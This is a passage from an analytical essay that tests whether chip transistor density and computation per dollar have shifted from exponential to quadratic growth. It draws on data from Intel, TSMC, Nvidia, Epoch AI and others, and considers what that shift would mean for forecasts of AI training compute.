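The S-curve had fitted the earlier data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, which gives the newest models most of the weight. Penalizing the S-curve for its extra parameter would not have changed the ranking. With 15 models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds 2.7 points for that parameter, but the better fit lowers the S-curve's score by about 38 points relative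 to the exponential's.

They also proposed a second model, which multiplies one S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so Opus 4.6's performance didn't refute it. They offered it as a plausible alternative, not a rigorous forecast, and said that a new breakthrough could keep growth going. In November, METR published a later report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the report found that growth was still exponential, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. So the predicted levelling-off had not appeared four months after the two curves were expected to diverge.

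The measurements are less certain than transistor counts, but probably not uncertain enough to make either S-curve fit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The meaning of the trend is more open to dispute. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are shorter than extrapolations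 from METR's chart by factors of 33 and 41 at an 80 percent success rate.

For anyone who doesn't understand what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a default: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age T ends within the next x years is x/(T + x). He dates rapid progress in AI from 2019, which made the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 2/9, or 22 percent, and the median is another seven years. (The average is infinite, because the formula leaves a small chance of extremely long survival.)

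Alexander's three examples are all forecasts that went wrong, so they can't show how often such forecasts go wrong. Trends that did stop are a useful check on the rule. Clock speeds rose for 23 years, counting from 1981. In 1985 the rule would have given a median end date of 1989, 15 years too early. In 2000 it would have given 2019, with only a 17 percent chance of an end by 2004. The airspeed record, which Alexander mentions, has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Counting from the first powered flight in 1903, the rule would have given a median end date of 2049 if applied in 1976.

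For any trend that stops, the rule's median end date is too early during the first half of the trend's life and too late during the second, so a few stopped trends can't refute the rule. A proper test would need a large sample of trends, chosen without knowing how they ended and checked at random dates. When people ask whether a trend will end, they often already see signs of trouble, which the trend's age doesn't reflect.

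Alexander recommends the rule only when nothing better is available, and says an engineer could have worked out the limit for ramjets. Such knowledge doesn't help predict accidents like the floods that interrupted the fall in hard-drive prices. But much is known about chips, including the minimum gate pitch and manufacturers' plans for the next decade, so their age alone is a poor basis for a forecast.

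Alexander counts from the last change in a trend, so the rule's result also depends on when that change occurred. If transistor counts have followed the same trend since 1975, the chance of a change within ten years is 16 percent. But transistor density has already slowed, and if its current trend began ten years ago, the chance of another change within ten years is 50 percent. The rule therefore can't replace a test for a switch date.

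## What do transistor counts show?

Quadratic growth can't describe the whole history of transistor counts. The Intel 4004, an early microprocessor released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors. If the number per chip had grown from there in proportion to the square of the time since 1959, where Moore's first chart begins, it would have reached about 61,000 by 2021. Apple's M1 Max, released that year, has 57 billion.

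Changing the start date doesn't make a quadratic fit the transistor counts. The quadratic that passes through both chips starts four days before the 4004 and reaches 7.4 billion transistors by 1989, when Intel's 80486 had 1.2 million. A curve that starts in 1959 must grow as time to the power 10.4 to pass through both chips, and even that curve is 26 times too high in 1989. Doubling every two years from the 4004 gives 1.2 million transistors in 1989 and 77 billion in 2021.

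The quadratic claim can therefore only be about a recent switch, and transistor counts per chip show little sign of one. *Is Moore's law slowing down?* (Oswald, 2024) fitted an exponential to the counts for 236 processors from 1970 to 2023 and found a doubling time of about 2.1 years. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of a newer version of the same public list, found 2.12 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.05 to 2.20.

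In the same analysis, the doubling time rose from 2.08 years in the earlier part of the record to 2.44 years in the later part, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The midpoints of the two parts are 28 years apart, so the doubling time lengthened by about 0.013 years per year, whereas quadratic growth would require 0.35. The exponential also explains much less of the variation among the later chips, probably because "microprocessor" now covers everything from phone chips to large server packages.

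Oswald also fitted a logistic curve, but the counts couldn't determine its ceiling. The fitting procedure returned his starting guess both when he guessed 10¹² transistors and when he guessed 10¹⁵. He then allowed any ceiling between those two values and found that the inflection point most likely falls between 2030 and 2040, though he doesn't consider this a clear signal. Cerebras's second Wafer-Scale Engine, with 2.6 trillion transistors, already exceeds the lowest ceiling he allowed, if a whole wafer counts as a chip.

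### S-curves in Intel's chips

To separate the effect of smaller transistors from that of larger chips, *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) uses the densest chip found for each year from 1959 to 2013. The early chips came from Fairchild and the later ones from Intel, which stopped publishing transistor counts and die sizes in 2014.

The area of these chips doubled every 8.3 years, so transistor density grew more slowly than the number of transistors per chip. Density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months afterwards, while the number per chip doubled every 14 and then every 25 months.

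An exponential with one change of rate fitted the densities poorly. Its errors were strongly correlated, and it underestimated density for every year after 1999. Burg and Ausubel got a better fit by adding two logistic curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008. Each curve took 9.5 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. The Akaike criterion, corrected for small samples, was lower, and therefore better, for the sum of the two curves (−40) than for the exponential (−26).

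A gap of 14 points would be decisive if the errors were independent, but they are correlated, so it is weaker evidence. Burg and Ausubel also didn't test a power of time. Their second S-curve levels off at 10 million transistors per square millimetre, but Intel's own processors reached 14 million in 2015. Burg and Ausubel expected another surge to follow, so this doesn't refute their paper. But if a new S-curve can be added whenever density passes the predicted limit, the model is little help in predicting where density will end up.

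The six growth cycles and the linear decade that eeNews Europe reported come from the same paper. Burg and Ausubel could also divide the record into six S-curves, one for each cycle, with midpoints in 1966, 1972, 1980, 1991, 1999 and 2008. In a typical cycle, density rose about tenfold in six years and then hardly changed for at least three. They link the cycles to particular inventions, such as silicon gates for the third and deep-ultraviolet lithography for the sixth.

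Six S-curves fitted slightly better than two, with a corrected Akaike score of −46. But the six curves have 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly figures, and the algorithm that found them searched for steep stretches followed by flat ones. Yearly records tend to form a staircase anyway, because density jumps when a new manufacturing process is introduced and then stays the same until the next one. Burg and Ausubel didn't check how often their method would find pulses in artificial exponential data.

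They drew one more S-curve through the midpoints of the six pulses, a step they call "a speculative leap". The curve suggests that density will level off after one or two more pulses. If each brought the usual tenfold gain, the ceiling would be 100 million or a billion transistors per square millimetre. The densest chips have already passed 100 million.

A decade of linear growth in transistor density is weak evidence for polynomial growth. Burg and Ausubel write that density over the past decade "conforms to a linear trend", but their figures for Intel's chips after 2013 are unofficial estimates that they couldn't confirm. They don't report testing the straight line against other curves, and they interpret the slowdown as the middle of an S-curve, where growth is nearly linear for a while.

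Intel's chips from that decade fit an exponential better than a straight line or a quadratic. Its densest processor had 1.7 million transistors per square millimetre in 2004 and 8.8 million in 2012. Between those points, a straight line would give 5.2 million in 2008, a quadratic 4.5 million and an exponential 3.8 million. The actual record in 2008 was 3.8 million. All three curves are too high for 2011, but the exponential is again the closest.

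Intel later fell behind its competitors, so its chips are a poor guide to the whole industry. Its 2023 Sapphire Rapids server processor has about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, while Apple's A17 phone chip from the same year has 183 million.

### Zhang's gradual slowdown

In full, Zhang's formula for transistor density, which needs no switch date, is

log(density) = a·x/ln x + b, where x = year − 1943

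The constants a and b come from the fit. Differentiating gives a growth rate proportional to (ln x − 1)/(ln x)², which falls very slowly. If density doubled every two years in 1975, it would double every 2.3 years in 2022. By then the doubling time would be lengthening by 0.005 years per year, about a seventieth of the rate under quadratic growth.

This is a smaller slowdown than Zhang describes, since he puts the current doubling time at more than three years. Part of the reason is the choice of 1943 as the origin, because a later origin makes the curve bend more. Work on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, began in 1943, but Zhang calls this a coincidence, and the first transistor came four years later. With an origin in 1959, the doubling time rises from 2.0 years in 1975 to 2.5 in 2022. With 1967, the choice that comes closest to Zhang's figure, it rises to 2.7. No origin gives two years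 in 1975 and more than three in 2022.

Zhang's charts show that his curve fits the data better than Moore's law does. But he doesn't report his curve's error or compare the curve with a logistic or a power of time, so the charts can't show that density is growing faster than a polynomial.

One of his other fits does amount to polynomial growth. He suggests that the logarithm of single-core performance rises in proportion to ln t, so performance grows as a fixed power of time, but he doesn't give the exponent. This fit isn't direct evidence about density, though, because single-core performance depends heavily on clock speed.

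### The doubling-time test on finished chips

The doubling time of density offers a more direct test. If it rose from two years in 1975 to just over three in 2022, it lengthened by about 0.02 years per year, which implies a growth exponent of about 30. By Burg and Ausubel's figures, the doubling time was already 33 months in the mid-1970s, which would make the lengthening even smaller.

But an average over 47 years can hide a late switch to quadratic growth. After such a switch, the doubling time would rise from two years to three in only about three years. The test therefore has to focus on the past 10 to 15 years.

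Nvidia's largest data-centre GPUs provide a fairly consistent series for this period. The newest, Rubin, consists of two large dies joined in one package, and Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors. Each die measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

| Year | GPU | Transistors (billion) | Area (mm²) | Density (million per mm²) |
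|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | GK110 | 7.1 | 561 | 12.6 |
| 2016 | GP100 | 15.3 | 610 | 25.1 |
| 2020 | A100 | 54.2 | 826 | 65.6 |
| 2022 | H100 | 80 | 814 | 98 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 336 | about 1,600 | at most 210 |

The number of transistors rose 47-fold in 14 years, doubling about every 2.5 years. Higher density increased the count by a factor of about 17, larger dies by 1.4 and the second die by 2. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* also counts several dies in one package as a single chip, because programmers can use them as one. Counted this way, transistors per chip can stay close to Moore's law even while density falls behind.

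Dies can't get much larger, because 800 square millimetres is about the limit of what chip makers can produce. Further growth in area will have to come from adding dies. Nvidia had planned a four-die version of Rubin but reportedly cancelled it because of technical problems, according to HWCooling.

Transistor density alone doubled every 3.4 years between 2012 and 2020 and every 3.6 years between 2020 and 2026. The midpoints of these periods are seven years apart, so the doubling time lengthened by about 0.03 years per year, which implies an exponent of about 22. This estimate is imprecise, and it falls to about 8 if the calculation starts with Nvidia's GF100 of 2010, which had 6.1 million transistors per square millimetre.

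Extrapolating from the densities of 2012 and 2020 gives a similar result. A quadratic reaches 133 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026, and an exponential reaches 226 million. Rubin, at up to 210 million, is much closer to the exponential. Its true density is somewhat lower, because the package also contains two smaller input and output dies that the table leaves out. But those dies would together have to cover more than 900 square millimetres to bring Rubin down to the quadratic.

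### A better case for a quadratic

GPUs lag behind advances in manufacturing, because Nvidia doesn't use each new process as soon as it appears. Rubin uses a version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which TSMC introduced in late 2022. Growth in the transistor density that manufacturers' newest processes allow has slowed more sharply.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) lists gains of 82, 74 and 88 percent for TSMC's three steps from N12 to N5. TSMC forecast only 30 percent for the next step, N3E, and a little over 10 percent for the one after, N2. The steps were also taking longer. Gwennap reports in *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* that TSMC's 3-nanometre chips were due three years after its 5-nanometre ones, although the company aims for two years between steps.

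To compare processes, analysts usually calculate the density of a standard mix of circuits. Angstronomics' *the truth of tsmc 5nm* explains the method. It uses a simple logic gate with 4 transistors, which is three gate pitches wide, and a storage circuit with 32 transistors, which is 19 gate pitches wide. With the usual weights of 60 and 40 percent, the formula is

density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) / (gate pitch × cell height)

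imec's dimensions for N2 give 233 million transistors per square millimetre. This is close to the 236 million in TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025). The research firm TechInsights has a much higher estimate of 313 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*.

The next table compares the transistor densities of the leading processes since 2012, first Intel's and then TSMC's, with three curves drawn through the first and last values. Densities are in millions of transistors per square millimetre, and the value for N2 is the lower estimate.

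| Year | Process | Density | Quadratic | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 275) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Intel 22 nm | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2014 | Intel 14 nm | 38 | 32 | 23 | 30 |
| 2018 | TSMC N7 | 91 | 85 | 54 | 92 |
| 2020 | TSMC N5 | 138 | 120 | 82 | 139 |
| 2023 | TSMC N3E | 182–215, depending on the cells | 185 | 155 | 206 |
| 2025 | TSMC N2 | 236 | 236 | 236 | 236 |

A single exponential doesn't fit the transistor counts. It is about 40 percent too low for 2014, 2018 and 2020, while the quadratic is never more than 15 percent off. The quadratic's origin is 2007, which is also the origin that matches imec's plans up to 2033.

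The doubling-time test gives a consistent result. The calculated density doubled every 2.3 years between 2012 and 2018 and every 5.1 years between 2018 and 2025. The doubling time therefore lengthened by 0.42 years per year, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. With TechInsights' estimate for N2, the exponent is 2.9. Quadratic growth has an exponent of 2, which lies between these values, and this is the best evidence for it in the record of transistor counts and densities.

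The evidence is still thin, because the series has six points from two manufacturers and the uncertainty about N2 alone changes the exponent by more than one. An exponential that slowed around 2020 to one doubling every six or seven years would also fit the recent figures and imec's roadmap.

The logistic in the table also fits about as well as the quadratic, though it has an extra parameter. TSMC's A14 process may rule out the logistic's ceiling of 275 million, because the planned gain over N2 would take logic density to at least 283 million. If TechInsights is right, N2 has already passed the ceiling. But the quadratic would reach 324 million in 2028, so A14 could also arrive too late, or increase density too little, to keep up with quadratic growth.

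Growth in memory density has slowed even more than growth in logic density. SRAM stored 25 megabits per square millimetre at N7, according to SemiWiki, and TSMC gives about 38 megabits for N2. At that rate, density doubles only about every 12 years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* shows that the size of a memory cell didn't change between N5 and N3E.

Nvidia's GPUs avoided much of this slowdown, partly because they adopted each process late and partly because they came closer to the density it allows. The A100 reached 72 percent of N7's calculated density. Rubin roughly matches N3E's calculated density, if it has about 210 million transistors per square millimeter. Neither source of extra growth can last indefinitely.

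The next generations of GPUs should show whether density growth in finished chips will slow as well. To keep doubling every 3.6 years, density would have to reach about 310 million transistors per square millimetre by 2028. SemiWiki reports that N2 offers a little over 15 percent more chip density than N3. That increase would bring a GPU like Rubin to only about 240 million.

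## What does computation per dollar show?

Slower growth in transistor density matters to most buyers only if it also slows growth in computation per dollar. Records of computation per dollar go back further than transistor counts, because people bought mechanical calculators long before chips existed. But computation per dollar is harder to measure, because the machines, their tasks and their prices have all changed.

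### The long record

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices, from early calculators to the PCs of 2006. He measured their speed relative to that of a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80.

Nordhaus linked several tests because no single one suits both an adding machine and a PC. For the earliest machines he used the time an addition takes, then formulas that include memory and word length, and finally the benchmark programs that reviewers run on PCs. Errors could build up along such a chain, so a colleague checked the result by timing 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell PC. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person by this test, and 410 billion times as fast according to the index. Estimates over short periods are less reliable. For the same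 30 PCs over 11 months, performance per dollar improved at 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on another, and Nordhaus never found out why the rates differed.

Between 1850 and 2006, computation per dollar rose about 7 trillion-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. The trend breaks most clearly in 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Until then, mechanical calculators had improved on a skilled clerk perhaps tenfold. The early data are sparse, and estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, but errors of that size can't explain a break followed by sixty years of growth at about 45 percent a year.

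Computation per dollar grew fast but unevenly after 1945. Its doubling time was 1.6 years from 1955 to 1965, 1.9 years from 1965 to 1975, and 3.2 years from 1975 to 1985. The doubling time then fell to 0.9 years from 1985 to 1995, although an analyst in 1985 could have taken the earlier slowdown for the start of a power law with an exponent of about 5.

Nordhaus could not explain the slow period, which falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Sandberg and Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s. This is only weak confirmation of Nordhaus's finding, because both studies relied on John McCallum's collection of computer prices.

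Koh and Magee published the other main long record in 2006. They followed three tasks (storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it) through every technology used for them. Storage, for example, runs from punch cards through magnetic tape and disks to optical disks. For each task they tracked performance and performance per dollar, and they considered all six series roughly exponential.

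*Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation* (Magee, 2008) uses this kind of evidence against logistic growth. A logistic curve fitted to Moore's original data levels off below 10,000 components per chip, but by 2008 chips had about a billion. Magee also rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. Calculation had already improved about ten-million-fold before Moore made his forecast, and more than 40 other long records show exponential progress, at 1 to 45 percent a year, without any published target. So exponential growth doesn't need a target, though one may have helped chip makers keep up their unusually fast pace.

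*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) takes a similar view, that short stretches of these records can look like S-curves but the long trends are exponential. Both works track the best performance available from any technology, so a limit on one technology no longer affects the record once a successor exceeds that limit.

### Faster than exponential

Nagy and colleagues reanalysed Koh and Magee's six series with the λ formula, allowing for correlated errors. The estimated λ was statistically significantly below zero in every series, so they rejected exponential growth in favour of faster growth. Quadratic growth would require a λ of +1/2, which is on the opposite side of zero from all six estimates.

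When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks at a steady pace. If λ were −0.05 and the doubling time started at two years, the doubling time would shrink by about 0.035 years per year and reach zero after 58 years, when performance would become infinite. Nagy and colleagues calculated such dates for their six series, but the margins of error were too wide for the dates to be very informative.

Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, argue that such a date marks the latest time by which growth must change form. Their example is a 1960 study of world population, which fitted a curve of this kind and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. Population left that curve decades ago and has grown almost linearly since about 1970, by roughly 70 to 90 million people a year. So growth can slow from faster than exponential to slower than quadratic without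 reaching a ceiling.

Nagy and colleagues also tried two other curves that bend upwards. One joins two exponentials at a date chosen by the fitting procedure. The other is Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil considers growth proportional to a power of W, his measure of knowledge. Any power above 1 corresponds to a negative λ and makes W infinite at a finite date. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite resources, and prefers growth proportional to W·log W, which he attributes to a network effect. The logarithm of W then grows exponentially, so W never becomes infinite.

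The two-piece exponential did better than the λ curve on five of the six measures by the Bayesian criterion, and the double exponential did worse on four. The differences were too small to rank the three curves, which stay close together over the period the data cover but diverge widely afterwards.

A statistical test also favored the two-piece exponential over the plain one in all six series. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it doesn't account for the search for a break date. Nagy and colleagues expected the two-piece curve to forecast poorly, since a trend that has broken once can break again.

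The possibility of another break in the trend matters more to the quadratic claim than the sign of λ does. *What Next?* divides the record into three exponentials, with price-performance doubling every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. Taken together, these successively steeper exponentials have a negative λ, even though the growth rate within each is constant. The six negative estimates rule out quadratic growth over the past century, but the data end in the early 2000s, so the estimates can't show whether quadratic growth began later. Muehlhauser and Rieber's longer series for calculations per dollar still showed no break as of 2014.

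### Why innovations might produce any of these curves

In the model from which Nagy and colleagues derive the λ formula, an advance has to wait for the slowest of its many requirements. If the requirements are sufficiently independent, the probability that the advance has arrived by time t is usually close to

F(t) = exp(−(1 + λ(α + βt))^(−1/λ))

This is the general distribution for the largest of many random numbers, here the longest of many delays. Nagy and colleagues assume that unit cost equals −log F(t). An advance is then expensive when it would be surprisingly early, and its cost falls towards zero as its arrival becomes certain. Performance is one over unit cost, so it equals (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), which is the λ formula again.

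| How long delays can last | Distribution of the longest delay | λ | Growth in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never beyond a fixed date | Reversed Weibull | Below 0 | Faster than exponential |
| No limit, but very long delays are extremely rare | Gumbel | 0 | Exponential |
| No limit, and very long delays are fairly common | Fréchet | Above 0 | A power of time |

Taken literally, the negative estimates mean that every requirement is certain to be met by a fixed date, which is hard to believe of any technology. Growth would become quadratic only if very long delays became much more common, and nothing in the model would make them more common.

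### Graphics processors since 2006

Progress appeared to have slowed by 2017. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that computing speed per dollar was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter-century. The estimate used manufacturers' theoretical speeds for GPUs, which offered the most computation per dollar. In a separate collection of prices and benchmark scores, computation per dollar doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

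If the old and new figures are comparable, the doubling time had tripled from 1.2 years. Grace (2017), who summarised the project, thought the slowdown was probably real but called the data "a real mess". Recent hardware often looked much cheaper than the old trend predicted, though slower progress should have made it more expensive. Different definitions of performance or a burst of faster growth between the two periods could explain this.

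AI Impacts saw no slowing from 2011 to 2017, but the data were much too noisy to distinguish quadratic from exponential growth. Over those six years, a quadratic with the same start and end as an exponential never differs from it by more than about 10 percent, even though the quadratic's doubling time rises from about 2.7 to 4.7 years.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used a larger sample of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 for *Trends in GPU price-performance*. It found that computation per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs that offered the best value each month and 2.07 years for those that AI researchers used, although the shorter time may partly reflect laboratories moving to better GPUs. Earlier estimates for GPUs had ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

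The LessWrong post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argued in 2023 that such estimates miss the longer trend because they cover a single technology. The post added AMD's RX 7600, a $270 graphics card that performs 21.4 trillion operations per second, to Kurzweil's chart of the twentieth century. The card lay on Kurzweil's double exponential. On this view, GPUs are on one S-curve of many, and a steeper one will follow. The doubling time on the long curve was 0.93 years in 2023 and still shrinking, which implied roughly a thousandfold gain by 2030, compared with tenfold for an ordinary exponential.

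Commenters objected that the post gave no theoretical reason for a double exponential and that transistors can't be smaller than atoms. The author answered that larger factories and better manufacturing can lower prices even if chips stop getting faster, but conceded that the curve was fitted by eye.

A former chip designer offered more informative figures. Performance per dollar rose a hundredfold between 1997 and 2003, but the next hundredfold gain took nine years and the one after that eleven. The doubling time therefore lengthened from 0.9 to 1.7 years, which contradicts a double exponential. The slowdown was also far smaller than under quadratic growth, where each hundredfold gain takes ten times as long as the one before. The second gain would then have taken 60 years instead of nine.

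### The effect of shorter numbers

Estimates also differ because they count different kinds of arithmetic. Much scientific work needs numbers of 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks usually work with 16 or 8. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. AI chips also have tensor cores, which are circuits built to multiply grids of numbers. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

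This can easily distort a comparison, as a table in the LessWrong post shows. It lists Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card, at 83 trillion operations per second, and the H100, which costs about $30,600, at 3,958 trillion. On these figures, the H100 offers 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. But a commenter pointed out that the first speed is for ordinary arithmetic, while the second is for 8-bit arithmetic on tensor cores, with a shortcut that skips zeros. With the same arithmetic and shortcut, the RTX 4090 reaches 1,321 trillion operations per second and offers about six times as much computation per dollar as the H100.

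Engineers can't keep gaining speed from shorter number formats indefinitely. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Suppose the underlying technology doubles computation per dollar every 2.5 years, and a switch to tensor cores and shorter numbers adds a tenfold gain spread over ten years. The measured doubling time is then 1.4 years during the switch and 2.5 years afterwards. Measured growth would slow even though the underlying technology had improved at a constant rate.

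Epoch AI finds that AI hardware speed doubles about every 2.3 years in 16-bit arithmetic and at a similar pace in 32-bit. Much of the additional growth therefore comes from switching between number formats rather than from faster progress within one.

One way to compare chips from different years is to count operations in only one number format. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which leaves out much of what AI developers have gained. Another way is to multiply the number of operations by the length of each number in bits, as *What Next?* did for its chart. An 8-bit operation then counts half as much as a 16-bit one, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score, but adding tensor cores still does.

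### The doubling-time test

Epoch AI uses this second method in its newest series, which covers 24 kinds of AI chip sold from 2023 to 2025. It divides the combined performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold over the period. The fitted growth rate is 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent), which means a doubling every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3). Epoch AI (2026) still gave this growth rate in November.

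| Period | Hardware | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 1.5 |
| 1955–65 | Computers | 1.6 |
| 1965–75 | Computers | 1.9 |
| 1975–85 | Computers | 3.2 |
| 1985–95 | Computers | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 |
| 2006–21 | GPUs, 32-bit (Epoch AI) | 2.5 |
| 2011–17 | GPUs, benchmark scores (AI Impacts) | 3.7 |
| 2023–25 | AI chips, adjusted for number length (Epoch AI) | 1.7 |

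The doubling time has risen and fallen, whereas under quadratic growth it would have lengthened steadily. If growth had been quadratic since the middle of the 2006–21 period, the doubling time would have reached about 6.3 years by 2024, and price-performance would have been growing by about 12 percent a year. The low end of Epoch AI's interval is three times that growth rate. The GPU and AI-chip series cover different hardware and different arithmetic, but for the data to fit quadratic growth, this difference would have to account for nearly three quarters of the growth since 2023.

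A quadratic that began only in 2023 is much harder to rule out. In the next table, every curve except the double exponential starts at a growth rate of tenfold in seven years, which the LessWrong post gave for ordinary exponential growth.

| Curve from early 2023 | Predicted gain by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Double exponential | At least 7.8-fold |
| Exponential | 2.5-fold |
| Logistic, with a ceiling at 100 times the starting level | 2.5-fold |
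| Quadratic | 2.1-fold |

The actual gain of 2.5-fold is far below the double exponential. The post was about the best value available rather than the average purchase, but that fell short too. Google's TPU v6e, the best value among the chips that Epoch AI lists separately, offered only 4.6 times as much computation per dollar in late 2025 as the best-value group of chips had in early 2023. The other three curves are too close together to distinguish with less than three years of data.

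Most of the growth in those three years also came in a single step. Price-performance grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell chips accounted for a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and almost four fifths a year later, while the price-performance of each model hardly changed. The confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run pace, which depends on when the next generation arrives and how much better it is.

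Comparing individual chips covers a longer period. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's figures, corrected for inflation since 2020, imply a doubling time of about 1.3 years from the P100 to the A100 of 2020, and 2.4 years from the A100 to the GB300. That would mean the doubling time lengthened by 0.24 years per year, which corresponds to a growth exponent of about 3.

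This is the closest the recent price record comes to quadratic growth, but it depends on tensor cores. The P100 had none, while those in the A100 do 16-bit arithmetic four times as fast as its ordinary circuits. The comparison covers only three chips, so leaving out that gain reverses the result. Without it, the doubling time before 2020 would have been about 3.6 years, and progress would have sped up afterwards.

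### When prices and technology move apart

The price of a computer covers more than its processor. Nordhaus notes that in late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell PC that contained it cost $809. The rest of the price covered the disk drive, ports, software and assembly, which probably don't get cheaper as quickly as processors. As these extras make up more of the price, computation per dollar can grow more slowly for the whole machine even if the processor keeps improving at the same rate.

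Profit margins also affect computation per dollar. The TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much as the GB300 in Epoch AI's data, but Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, whereas the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. According to a comment on the LessWrong post, Nvidia made an operating profit of $33 billion on revenue of $61 billion in the year to January 2024. If competition had eliminated that profit, the same chips would have offered about 2.2 times as much computation per dollar, a gain equal to nearly two years' progress at the recent pace. AMD had almost no room to cut prices, since it made a profit of $0.4 billion on revenue of $23 billion.

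Shortages have the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of finished AI chips in 2025 depended more on advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of DRAM beside the processor) than on processor dies. By 2026, demand from AI data centres had also made memory scarce for other buyers.

If more expensive memory raised a computer's price by 25 percent, its computation per dollar would fall by 20 percent even though its performance hadn't changed. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, that drop would cancel about ten months of progress.

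Epoch AI's series wouldn't show a similar shock to AI chips. It ends in 2025, includes only the price of the chip or module, not the server, and uses a fixed price for each model except the H100 and H200. A series that followed market prices would show the shock, but if memory stayed expensive for a few years, an analyst could easily mistake the longer doubling time for a change in the type of growth curve.

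Prices alone don't show whether such a slowdown will last. Memory may become cheap again once manufacturers add capacity, but hard-drive prices stayed comparatively flat for years after the Thai floods. Transistor density and operations per joule help identify the cause. A shortage raises prices without making new chips less dense or efficient, so if both measures keep growing at their old rates while computation per dollar stalls, the market is a more likely cause than the technology.

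## What would quadratic growth change in forecasts of AI?

Many forecasts of AI start from the amount of computation that goes into training a model, because more computation has generally produced better models. This amount has two factors:

training computation = spending × computation per dollar

Quadratic growth in chips would slow only the second factor. How much that matters to a forecast depends on how fast spending is growing.

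### Where recent growth came from

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Computation per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The figures are consistent despite covering different periods, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in computation, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

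Breaking the growth down by physical cause gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Only the increase in chip speed reflects better hardware, while more chips and longer runs both cost money. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, at about nine months, because longer ones would no longer make economic sense.

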